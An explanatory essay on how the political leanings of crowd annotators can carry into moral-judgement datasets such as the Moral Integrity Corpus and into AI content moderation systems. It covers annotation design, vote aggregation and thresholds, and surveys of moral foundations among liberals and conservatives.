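# How political differences in moral judgement affect automated moral reasoning and content moderation

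## Moral rules of thumb and the systems trained on them

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service will carry. On large services, much of this work is done by moderation systems, software that reads a text and then allows, flags, removes or rewrites it. Many of these systems take their standards from annotators, usually paid crowd workers, who read sample texts and record a judgement about each one. The system learns from these judgements to make similar ones about texts that no annotator has seen.

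Surveys, most of them American, find that liberals and conservatives weigh moral considerations differently. (Here, as in American usage, "liberal" means left-leaning and "conservative" means right-leaning, usually based on how people describe themselves.) If most of the annotators lean one way, the system's verdicts might lean the same way and might suit some users better than others. This is a guess until someone tests it on a real dataset and system.

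For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected short moral judgements about chatbot replies and, unusually, asked the people who wrote the judgements about their politics. The chatbots are now outdated, but the dataset's design makes it easy to see where a person's moral outlook can enter the training data, which is hard to see in most commercial systems.

### The parts of a moderation system

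*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Spotify, divides moderation into two processes. The first, operationalisation, turns a general policy, such as a ban on hate speech, into something that a person or a program can apply. Policy staff write detailed guidelines, and annotators use them to label examples. Engineers then train a model on those examples to score new texts, and choose the threshold at which a score counts as a violation. In the second process, enforcement, reviewers and software apply the guidelines and the model to live content.

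People still help enforce moderation rules, but they now mostly review edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, label training data, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026).

The model learns the policy from labelled examples, so problems with the labels carry over into its verdicts. Palla and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree about how to label a text. When a platform revises its guidelines, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so a model can keep learning from judgements made under rules the platform has since dropped.

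### The rule of thumb

A rule of thumb is a one-sentence moral judgement about an action, such as "Breaking the law is wrong". An annotator writes it to explain what is right or wrong in a text, whereas a label such as "remove" records only a verdict. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the format, with examples such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

Forbes and colleagues began with 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were titles from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, 30,000 from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers read a situation and wrote between one and five rules for it, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it,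 make sense to someone who had never seen the situation, and be neither too broad nor too narrow. If the situation was that someone hadn't tipped a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague and a rule about last Tuesday was too specific, but a rule that shoppers needn't usually tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores was about right.

The workers produced 292,000 rules this way, and rules for the same situation often conflicted. For example, one rule about punching a friend who stole from you was that it is unacceptable to injure a person, and another was that it is OK to want revenge. Forbes and colleagues wanted both because they aimed to describe the norms people hold, not to judge which are correct.

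Workers then labelled each rule on twelve attributes, including how many people would probably agree with it, whether the action is legal, and which moral foundations the rule draws on. In moral foundations theory, an account from social psychology, these foundations are kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. Liberty is often added.

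When workers rated how good or bad an action was, they were instructed to record the rule's judgement, even if they thought it wrong. These ratings therefore can't be read as the workers' own opinions. Workers could express disagreement only by lowering their estimate of how many people would agree with the rule.

The project had 137 workers, 89% of them white and nearly all long resident in the United States. Forbes and colleagues had only a rough proxy for the workers' politics, the voting record of each worker's home state, and found small differences in some of the labels when they used it. They also used a model trained on the workers' rules to generate rules for 50,000 political news headlines. It generated slightly more rules about care and fairness for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and slightly more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets. The correlations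 were tiny, none above 0.05 in size. The model learned from the same pool of annotators for every headline, so this test compares the politics of the texts and can't show what rules a different pool would have produced.

### Building the Moral Integrity Corpus

Ziems and colleagues extended the rule of thumb from stories to conversations. They started with a public collection of nearly 5 million posts on AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and kept a question only if it and its top answer each contained a word from a dictionary of moral vocabulary and a strongly subjective word. They put the remaining 217,700 questions to three chatbots of the time (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo), producing 653,100 exchanges of one question and one reply each.

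Most of the replies were unusable because chatbots of that generation rambled. The researchers first dropped replies with no moral vocabulary. Then they trained a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to keep replies that made sense and had moral content. Pairs of workers labelled the training examples, and the researchers had to combine each pair's answers into one label, a step called aggregation. They counted a reply as having moral content if either worker thought it did. A stricter method would have removed replies that trouble only some people, which the researchers wanted to keep. About 93,500 exchanges remained, and the researchers had a random subset of 38,000 annotated.

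The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to be in the United States and answer at least six of seven test questions correctly. They then did a trial round, in which one of the researchers checked every submission and sent corrections. 186 people worked on the main task.

Three annotators worked independently on each exchange, and each wrote one rule of thumb. They then judged whether the chatbot's reply agreed with their rule, disagreed with it, or did neither. They also estimated what share of people worldwide would accept the rule, from under 1% to over 99%, rated how serious it is to break it, from 1 ("fine") to 5 ("worst"), and identified any moral foundations it draws on. Finally, each annotator wrote a revised answer to the original question that was either neutral or in line with the rule. Ziems and colleagues wanted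 the revised answers so that a future moderation system could suggest better replies as well as suppress bad ones.

Three annotations for each of 38,000 exchanges make 114,000, and these contain 99,000 distinct rules.

The paper's own illustration is a question about whether the chatbot ever smokes marijuana illegally. The chatbot replies that it does, to relax, and that it helps with anxiety. Four rules apply:

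| Rule of thumb | Does the reply fit the rule? | Moral foundation |
|---|---|---|
| "It is bad to use harmful substances." | No | Care |
| "It's okay to try recreational drugs." | Yes | Liberty |
| "Breaking the law is wrong." | No | Authority |
| "You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works." | Yes | Care and liberty |

A reasonable person could write any of these four rules, and many people would accept more than one. But a moderation system usually has to return a single verdict, and to reach one from this table it has to give some rules more weight than others.

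The labels in the foundation column are not fully reliable. The rule against harmful substances falls under care there, but the written instructions for annotators list "You shouldn't do drugs" as an example of sanctity. The two rules mean nearly the same thing, so the label can depend on the wording or on which example an annotator remembers.

### Who wrote the rules

Conservative-leaning workers made up 25% of the pool and wrote 22% of the annotations. Ziems and colleagues describe the pool as "primarily liberal". They also gave the workers a short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much each of the five core foundations matters to a person's sense of right and wrong. Liberal-leaning workers put care and fairness above the other three, while conservative-leaning workers weighted all five more evenly, as earlier American surveys had led the researchers to expect.

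In their questionnaire answers, the liberal and conservative workers who wrote the rules differed in what they said they cared about. Ziems and colleagues do not report whether the two groups also differed in the rules they wrote, their severity ratings or their consensus estimates.

Annotators' politics may or may not have influenced the corpus. The qualifying test pushed them towards a common way of labelling. For instance, a worker had to file "Lying is wrong" under loyalty to get full marks. This training probably narrows political differences in the foundation labels. It has much less effect on which rule an annotator chooses to write, such as whether the marijuana reply is paired with a rule about the law or one about medical freedom. If politics did influence the corpus, it seems more likely to have done so through the choice of rules than through the labels.

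A simpler problem with the consensus estimates is that workers in one country were guessing what the whole world thinks, and nobody checked their guesses against a survey. In one of the paper's worked examples, the estimate was that between 5% and 25% of people agree with the rule that people should have the right to end their own lives.

Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that "any collection of moral judgments will reflect the annotators' worldviews," and add that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be less religious and more educated than the general population. They also note that other popular moral datasets of the time did not record annotators' politics. Some later datasets do, including *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset about hate speech that also records its annotators' religion and moral questionnaire scores. But it had only five annotators, all graduate students, which is too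 few to separate the effect of politics from the effect of personality.

### What the models learned

The researchers trained two kinds of model on the corpus. The first kind writes rules. Given a question q and a reply a, it learns to maximize p(r | q, a), the probability of the annotator's rule r. Workers rated how relevant the rules were to the exchange on a scale from 1 to 5, and the best models averaged about 4.0, level with rules that people had written. But nearly 28% of the rules from one of the best models were irrelevant.

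The second kind of model reads a rule and predicts its labels. Its results appear below as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine how often the model is right when it assigns a label with how many of the true cases it finds. The shares come from the project's code repository, *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, by Ziems, Yu and colleagues. They add up to more than 100% because a rule can draw on several foundations.

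| Moral foundation | Share of the corpus | F1, best classifier | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51% | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| Fairness | 21% | 59.6 | 35.1 |
| Liberty | 19% | 58.0 | 32.1 |
| Loyalty | 19% | 62.7 | 48.2 |
| Authority | 18% | 54.3 | 37.8 |
| Sanctity | 11% | 40.8 | 30.8 |

Sanctity has the lowest F1 score by a wide margin, which Ziems and colleagues plausibly attribute to its rarity in the data. People also did worst on sanctity, but F1 scores tend to be lower for rare categories whoever does the labelling, so their result doesn't prove that sanctity is harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, a moderation system that relied on these labels would be least reliable on sanctity, which the conservative-leaning workers ranked closer to care than the liberal-leaning workers did.

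The classifier outscored people on every moral foundation, though people were better at judging whether a reply agreed with a rule (82.9 against 76.0). Ziems and colleagues take the classifier's result as a sign that the labels are internally consistent, and they may well be right. But consistency within one pool of annotators doesn't show that different pools would agree. A classifier trained on many thousands of labels from the same 186 people can learn their labelling habits, which a newcomer has had no chance to do. The high scores are therefore compatible with a model that has learned one group's way of sorting moral concerns.

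### Dependence and responsiveness

Ziems and colleagues hoped others would use the corpus to build a moderation system "sensitive to ideological and political difference". A system can be sensitive to politics in two different ways, only one of which is desirable.

Dependence, in which verdicts change with the annotators' politics, is the unintended kind. Suppose a platform trains its system on one pool of workers, and the system allows the marijuana reply. The platform then retrains it on a second pool, whose members more often write that breaking the law is wrong, and the system flags the same reply, even though the platform's policy and users haven't changed.

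A responsive system is designed to take account of people's different moral views. It might report that the marijuana reply conflicts with respect for the law but fits a belief in personal freedom, and leave the forum's moderators to weigh the two. Ziems and colleagues had this approach in mind. They contrasted their project with Delphi, a 2021 model that issued one moral verdict for everyone, and they wanted rules of thumb to describe moral assumptions without settling which are right.

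The corpus alone does not make a system responsive to different moral or political viewpoints. The rule-writing model learned p(r | q, a), the probability of a rule given a question and an answer, without accounting for who wrote the rule. A responsive version would need something more like p(r | q, a, v), where v is a viewpoint that a user or platform can set. The researchers had data on the workers' political leanings but did not give it to the model. They left to future work a politically sensitive moderation system in which domain experts would be in charge of moderation.

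Without that extra term, a model trained on a lopsided pool can be highly dependent and not responsive at all. It blends everyone's rules in the proportions found in the pool, and users can't tell from the output that a different pool might have led to a different answer.

### Moderation from a written policy

Newer moderation systems often work without thousands of examples labelled by annotators. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are given a policy in ordinary prose and reason from it to judge a text. ShieldGemma, another model of this type, estimates the probability that a text violates a written definition. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes it as counting any probability above 0.5 as a violation.

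With this design, a platform can change its standards by editing a paragraph. *Alignment Inertia* (2026), an audit of whether models follow such edits, includes a permissive policy and a restrictive one. The permissive policy removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanizes people on grounds such as race or religion, and it allows slurs that lack that intent. The restrictive policy removes slurs and anything else that could offend, "regardless of intent", and tells the model to remove a post when in doubt. Moral choices that were once spread across thousands of labels are now written in a few sentences that anyone with access can read and dispute.

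That is a gain in openness, but these systems still depend on annotators. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. The company also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform models that work from a written policy, and that it runs smaller, faster classifiers first to decide which content to send to the slower model. Palla and colleagues note that platforms often check whether a model interprets a policy correctly by comparing its decisions with labels from people. The written policy also doesn't fully control the model. Neumann and colleagues point out that the instructions of the company that built the model take priority when the two conflict.

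Large platforms are shifting moderation to AI anyway. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI in content enforcement over the next few years and keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board welcomes the potential benefits of such systems and lists inherent bias among the known risks. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had early, confidential access to the new system.

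Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some of Meta's own staff complain of systems that miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement by political affiliation are "baseless". It also said that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, a figure that depends on someone's judgement of what the right answers were.

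## How annotators' moral views could reach a system's verdict

An annotator's politics can affect a moderation system only through the answers the annotator records, and other people's decisions also affect whether a post is removed. Researchers choose whom to recruit, and annotators choose a rule and rate it. Engineers then merge the answers, train a model on them and set a threshold. Each of these steps can preserve, reduce or amplify a political difference.

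### Recruitment and the choice of rule

Recruitment matters when the pool of annotators differs from the people whose posts the system will judge, and small panels add to the problem. Suppose a pool is 75% liberal and 25% conservative, and researchers draw three annotators at random for each text. About 42% of the panels (0.75³) will contain no conservatives, compared with 12.5% if the pool were evenly split. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators to capture the spread of beliefs about a single text. They mention one project that used 641 annotators, but only for 15 texts.

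A lopsided pool of annotators does not distort the labels on a text that everyone judges alike. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which people in all eight countries surveyed rated support for mass murder as very harmful but differed widely over sexually explicit language. Some researchers leave divisive cases out. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that one of the datasets behind Delphi, the model that gave a single moral verdict for everyone, avoids dilemmas such as mercy killing and capital punishment. That keeps some political disagreement out of the labels, but users will still post about capital punishment, and the system will have to judge those posts without labels for such cases.

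An annotator who writes rules of thumb has to think of a rule before rating it. If a chatbot says it smokes marijuana for its anxiety, one annotator might write a rule about obeying the law and another a rule about treating anxiety. This difference does not appear as a disagreement in the data, because the two annotators rate different rules.

Examples and instructions probably narrow the range of rules that annotators submit. Ziems and colleagues gave their annotators a search bar to look up rules in the earlier Social Chemistry collection. An annotator who reuses one of those rules puts less of their own outlook into the corpus, though the rule may reflect the views of whoever first wrote it.

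### Severity and consensus

The annotators of the Moral Integrity Corpus rated rules they had written themselves. An annotator who thinks of the law when reading about marijuana probably cares about the law, and may rate breaking it as more serious than most people would. Annotators' estimates of how many people accept a rule could also be skewed if they generalize from the people they know.

To dampen this, Ziems and colleagues used a second task in which three new annotators rated each rule without seeing the conversation it came from. But people's ratings matched the corpus only loosely, with correlations of 0.30 for severity and 0.17 for consensus, where 1 is a perfect match. Politics may explain some of that mismatch, but people also use five-point scales differently, and the correlations can't separate the two.

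An invented blocking rule that uses the corpus's scales shows how ratings could change a verdict. The system blocks any reply that breaks a rule of thumb with a severity of at least 3 ("bad") and that at least 75% of people would accept. The table shows the results for the marijuana reply under two invented sets of ratings. Each cell gives the severity of breaking the rule of thumb, then the estimated share of people who accept it.

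| Rule of thumb | Does the reply fit the rule? | Pool A (invented) | Pool B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is bad to use harmful substances." | No | 2, 75–90% | 2, 75–90% |
| "It's okay to try recreational drugs." | Yes | 2, about 50% | 1, 5–25% |
| "Breaking the law is wrong." | No | 2, 75–90% | 3, 75–90% |
| "You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works." | Yes | 4, 75–90% | 2, about 50% |
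| **Verdict** | | **Allow** | **Block** |

The pools differ on three of the four rules, but only one of those differences affects the verdict. Pool B rates breaking the law as "bad", and pool A rates it as "unwise", one step milder. The much larger disagreement about medical treatment has no effect because the system uses only the rules that a reply breaks, so a permissive rule can never improve the verdict. An engineer could let permissive rules count in a reply's favour, but would then have to decide how much, which is another moral judgement.

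The consensus condition can prevent a removal. If pool B had estimated that only half of people accept the rule about the law, the reply would have stayed up however severe the rating. It would also have stayed up if nobody in pool B had thought of the law.

A model trained on the corpus would predict consensus less finely than the annotators rated it. Very few rules had the three lowest consensus labels, so Ziems and colleagues merged those labels into one, "controversial", before training. The model therefore can't distinguish a rule that half of people accept from one that almost nobody accepts. This doesn't affect the blocking rule above, but it would matter for a system meant to detect minority views.

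### Merging the answers

Many moderation datasets ask for a label instead of a rule, and aggregation can then be a simple vote. In another invented example, a liberal annotator calls a certain post offensive with probability 0.6, and a conservative annotator does so with probability 0.3. If w is the liberal share of the pool, a randomly chosen annotator calls the post offensive with probability

p = 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w).

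This comes to 0.525 for a pool that is 75% liberal and 0.45 for an evenly split pool. Now let three annotators vote. The label is "offensive" if all three say so or if exactly two do, which has probability

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The mostly liberal pool labels the post "offensive" about 54% of the time and the evenly split pool about 43%. The three-person vote widens the gap between the pools from 7.5 percentage points to 11 because opinion on this post is closely divided. A vote of three narrows the gap when fewer than about 21% of annotators, or more than about 79%, object to a post.

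Larger panels make the difference starker:

| Annotators per post | Chance of "offensive", pool 75% liberal | Chance of "offensive", evenly split pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 54% | 43% |
| 101 | 69% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 94% | under 0.1% |

As the panel grows, the share of its members who say "offensive" settles at the pool's average. One pool's average is above half and the other's is below, so large enough panels from the two pools give opposite labels. Adding annotators removes the noise from who happens to be on the panel, but not the skew from the make-up of the pool.

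With only three annotators, chance differences between panels hide the effect of the political skew. Two panels drawn from the same mostly liberal pool would disagree about this post 50% of the time, and two panels drawn from different pools would disagree 51% of the time. Detecting the influence of politics would therefore take many posts or many annotators, because a pair of labels on one post couldn't reveal it.

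The way votes are combined can matter more than the makeup of the pool. If a single "offensive" vote is enough, the mostly liberal pool gives the post that label 89% of the time and the evenly split pool 83%. If every annotator must vote "offensive", the figures fall to 14% and 9%. Researchers can also avoid the vote by training a model on the share of annotators who objected, or by keeping every annotator's answer, as Jiang and colleagues did when they trained an improved version of Delphi. The two pools then differ by the original 7.5 points, and no label flips at this stage.

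### Training, threshold and user

A trained model behaves much like a very large panel, because training averages out the random variation in individual labels but keeps the political skew of the annotator pool. Suppose the training data contain thousands of posts like the one in the example, each labelled by three annotators who are about as likely to call it offensive as not. A model that fits the data well will give such posts a 54% probability of being labelled "offensive" if the annotators came from the mostly liberal pool, and 43% if they came from the evenly split one. If the system flags everything that scores above 50%, the first model flags all of these posts and the second flags none.

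Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a very good model of this kind could only mimic the particular population that supplied its data, as it was at the time.

As with the classifier trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a high test score wouldn't reveal the skew. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi agreed with 92.8% of the crowd judgements held back for testing, but those judgements came from the same collection as the training data. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, describe existing evaluations as focused mainly on whether models match human judgements, as this test did.

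Language models train on huge amounts of other text before they see any labels, and what they learn from it might reduce the annotators' influence. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, or roughly 1,400 judgements. The underlying model may have already learned most of the relevant moral associations, which would leave less for annotators to add. Alternatively, a small number of labels may be enough to steer such a model, in which case a handful of annotators could have a great deal of influence. The accuracy figure fits both explanations. If the earlier text leans one way politically, the model may lean that way too, whoever the annotators are.

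The threshold determines which differences affect users. If the platform removes only posts that score above 70%, both models leave the example post up, so the annotators' politics don't change the outcome. They may still matter for other posts that score just above 70% with one pool of annotators and just below with the other. A higher threshold therefore helps only if liberals and conservatives agree more about posts that most people condemn, which seems likely for posts such as threats.

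The last stage is the user who receives the verdict. Suppose users judge the example post just as annotators of the same politics do. If the system flags it, 40% of liberal users and 70% of conservative users will think the system was wrong. If the system leaves it up, 60% of liberals and 30% of conservatives will think so. On a forum with equal numbers of each, fewer users will object if the post stays up (45% against 55%). On a forum that is 75% liberal, fewer will object if it is flagged (47.5% against 52.5%). A balanced pool of annotators is therefore not automatically the right one, and no pool makes a single verdict suit both groups equally. Appeals can correct some of these verdicts, but only for users who make the effort to appeal.

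### Opinions and written standards

The annotators who judged the example post gave their own opinions, which Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation. It works like a detailed survey, and disagreement between annotators is part of what the researchers want to know. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it, so disagreement means that somebody misread the standard or that the standard is unclear. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets were not deliberately designed for either approach. The resulting labels don't show a clear range of opinions or follow a consistent rule.

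In an experiment to show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
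| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Detailed guidelines raised it almost fourfold, but a short definition didn't raise it at all. Annotators given the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those asked for their personal feelings, so a platform that gives its annotators a one-line definition of hate speech may be collecting opinions without realising it. The comparison did not separate liberals from conservatives, but if guidelines suppress most kinds of personal differences, they should suppress political ones too.

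Whoever writes the standard still makes a political choice. Suppose a written standard clearly covers the post in the invented example. Liberal and conservative annotators might then both label it offensive 95% of the time. If the standard clearly exempts the post, both groups might label it offensive only 5% of the time. In both cases the annotators agree and the make-up of the pool hardly matters, because the person who wrote the standard settled the question before they started. High agreement is evidence that annotators followed the standard, but it would be just as high if half the country found that standard unfair.

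Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which belief to write into the guidelines, and that this can leave out minority views. They think the advantage is that people can read the chosen belief and challenge it, but that depends on the platform publishing it. In 2021, a whistleblower shared the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using.

Even a 300-page standard leaves gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a varied group of annotators even when a standard exists. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 paper on annotation methods, points out that the link between each guideline and the texts it applies to is lost during annotation. Someone inspecting the dataset later therefore can't tell whether a label came from the standard or from the annotator's own judgement.

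The Moral Integrity Corpus mixes the two approaches. Annotators chose their rules freely, but they had to pass a test on moral foundations that had right and wrong answers. Newer systems, in which a model instead of an annotator applies a policy written in ordinary prose, are closer to prescriptive annotation. In those systems, the politics of the policy's writers may matter more than those of the people who label the examples.

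### The authority of an average

Talat and colleagues, writing about Delphi, argue that an average of moral judgements has no special authority. They compare it with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no such answer, so treating them in the same way is a category error. The same objection would apply to a platform that defended a majority label as what most people think.

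They also argue that an average tends to preserve the status quo. Most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on crowd judgements could learn them. Moral views have changed through open disagreement, as they did over slavery, but a model that presents the current average as a verdict leaves dissenters nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy".

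Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes what people think. One can report that "people think abandoning babies is bad" without saying whether they are right. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing any of them. They also defend averaging people's judgements. If moral truths exist, many judgements together might come close to them, just as the average of many guesses comes close to the number of marbles in a jar. If not, the judgements are still the material from which people construct a morality. They don't take a position on whether moral truths exist.

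The marbles argument needs more than a large crowd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the classic result, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. A majority choosing between two options becomes more and more certain to be right as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and competent, meaning that each is right more often than not.

This applies to the invented post if we treat each pool's average as the chance that one of its members answers correctly. If the post is offensive, members of the mostly liberal pool are right 52.5% of the time, so a large panel of them will almost certainly be right. Members of the evenly split pool are right only 45% of the time, so a large panel of them will almost certainly be wrong. If the post is not offensive, these results are reversed. Nobody can tell which pool is competent without already knowing the answer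 the vote was supposed to supply. Independence is doubtful too, because crowd workers from similar backgrounds may well share the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence is also in fundamental tension with competence.

The comparison with a survey is a good defence of a dataset, but not of a moderation system. The World Values Survey reports its results by country or region, and nobody's post is removed because of them. A system that removes whatever most annotators disliked enforces their view, even if its builders didn't intend that. Jiang and colleagues accept part of this, since they oppose using Delphi to make real-life decisions. Talat and colleagues go further and hold that any model that outputs moral judgements is prescriptive, even if it carries a disclaimer.

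In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues offer a different defence, that learning from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing moral rules for a machine, which requires choosing the principles. They concede that the system also learns the crowd's shared prejudices, and they recommend correcting these with general principles of justice. But somebody has to choose those principles too, so that person's values can influence the verdict, as they can with written rules. A platform can reduce the influence of its annotators' politics by giving more influence to the author of its rules, or do the reverse, but it can't eliminate both.

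### The size of the effect

If this account is right, annotators' politics should matter most for texts that liberals and conservatives disagree about and that score close to the threshold. Politics should matter less when annotators apply a detailed standard. Hiring more annotators from the same source shouldn't reduce this effect.

None of this establishes how large the effect is. In the invented example, the two pools' averages differ by the change in the liberal share times the gap between liberals and conservatives, or 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Suppose this 30-point gap held for every post, posts were spread evenly from no support for the label "offensive" to full support, and a system followed its pool's average exactly. Switching pools would then change 7.5% of its verdicts. With a 5-point gap, it would change 1.25%, or one in 80. A platform might reasonably worry about the first figure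 and ignore the second. Measuring the actual gap requires real labels from annotators whose politics were recorded.

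## Surveys of moral values on the political left and right

For about twenty years, psychologists have surveyed liberals and conservatives about how much different moral concerns matter to them. A politically lopsided pool of annotators is probably a small worry if the two groups' answers barely differ, but a large difference could make a 30-point gap like the one in the invented example plausible. Most of these surveys are based on moral foundations theory, which is also the source of the foundation labels in the Moral Integrity Corpus.

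### The theory and its questionnaire

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004. They searched lists of virtues from many cultures for widespread concerns with a plausible evolutionary explanation. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) describes five of these concerns. It links care to the evolution of empathy, fairness to the exchange of favours, loyalty to the forming of coalitions, authority to the rank orders of primates, and sanctity (which these researchers usually call purity) to disgust at contamination. According to the theory, people are born ready to learn all five, and upbringing then strengthens some and weakens others.

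Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individual people, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups together. The political hypothesis is that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five more evenly. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) accordingly describe justice as half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth of it for conservatives.

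Most earlier psychologists defined morality in terms of justice, rights and welfare. Graham and colleagues point out that a survey limited to those topics would have made liberals appear to have more moral concerns than conservatives. A moderation policy that recognises only harm to individuals could have a similar effect, because annotators would have no way to record an objection to, say, a post mocking a sacrament.

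The standard questionnaire has 30 questions in two halves, as Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement. Both scales run from 0 to 5. These examples come from the version that Graham and colleagues used in 2009:

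| Foundation | Relevance question | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" | "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." |
| Fairness | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" | "Justice, fairness and equality are the most important requirements for a society." |
| Loyalty | "Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty" | "Loyalty to one's group is more important than one's individual concerns." |
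| Authority | "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for legitimate authority" | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." |
| Sanctity | "Whether or not someone did something disgusting" | "The government should try to help people live virtuously and avoid sin." |

A person's score on a foundation is the average of their answers about it. Someone who answers 5, 4 and 5 to the relevance questions on care, and 4, 4 and 2 to the statements, scores 24/6 = 4.0. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers also look at how much higher a person's care and fairness scores are than their scores on the other three foundations. The survey includes a decoy question about whether someone's belief in astrology is morally relevant. Graham and colleagues dropped anyone who rated it as relevant because they assumed those people weren't paying attention.

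### The four studies of 2009

In Study 1, 1,613 adults registered with the research website Project Implicit answered 15 relevance questions. Of these, 902 called themselves liberal and 264 conservative. The questions avoided topics such as gun rights, so that people couldn't answer by recalling what their side is supposed to believe. Politics predicted the scores on all five foundations in the expected direction, with coefficients averaging 0.25 in size. On average, then, a difference of one standard deviation in politics went with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the score. Age, gender, education and income were much weaker predictors. The pattern was the same in the United States, Britain and a mixed group from other countries.

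Liberals and conservatives also had a lot in common. People of all political views rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals did not, on average, rate the binding foundations as never relevant.

Study 2 surveyed 2,212 people in the United States and added moral statements to the relevance questions. In Study 3, visitors to YourMorals.org, a website run for this kind of research, said how much money it would take for them to do various unpleasant things in secret, such as kicking a dog in the head, burning their country's flag or signing a paper selling their soul. Answers ranged from doing it for free to refusing for any amount. The main analysis used the 6,619 of 8,193 participants who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.

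The coefficients below allow for other characteristics, such as age and education. Positive numbers mean higher scores among conservatives.

| Foundation | Relevance (Study 2) | Agreement with statements (Study 2) | Price of breaking a taboo (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
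| Sanctity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The differences on the binding foundations are in the same direction in every study, though their size varies a great deal. The results for care and fairness reverse in Study 3, where conservatives required slightly more money to break these rules. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to trade away any moral rule. That may well be right, but it means that which group appears more caring depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

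Study 3 also included 1,034 libertarians, who were the most willing of any group to break taboos for money. Their answers resembled those of liberals more than those of conservatives. A project that filled its conservative quota with libertarians might therefore add very little concern for loyalty, authority or sanctity.

Study 4 used sermons instead of questionnaires, comparing 69 from Unitarian churches, which are politically liberal, with 34 from Southern Baptist churches. A program counted words linked to each foundation. The counts fitted the hypothesis except for loyalty, where Unitarians used far more of the relevant words. Raters who didn't know which church a passage came from then read the most influential words in context, and found that Unitarians often used words such as "group" and "individual" to question group loyalty. After this correction, all five differences were in the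 predicted direction. But when the psychologist Jeremy Frimer repeated and extended the analysis in 2020 on much larger collections of text, only 30% of the tests succeeded, and the effects were about 38 times smaller than the original ones.

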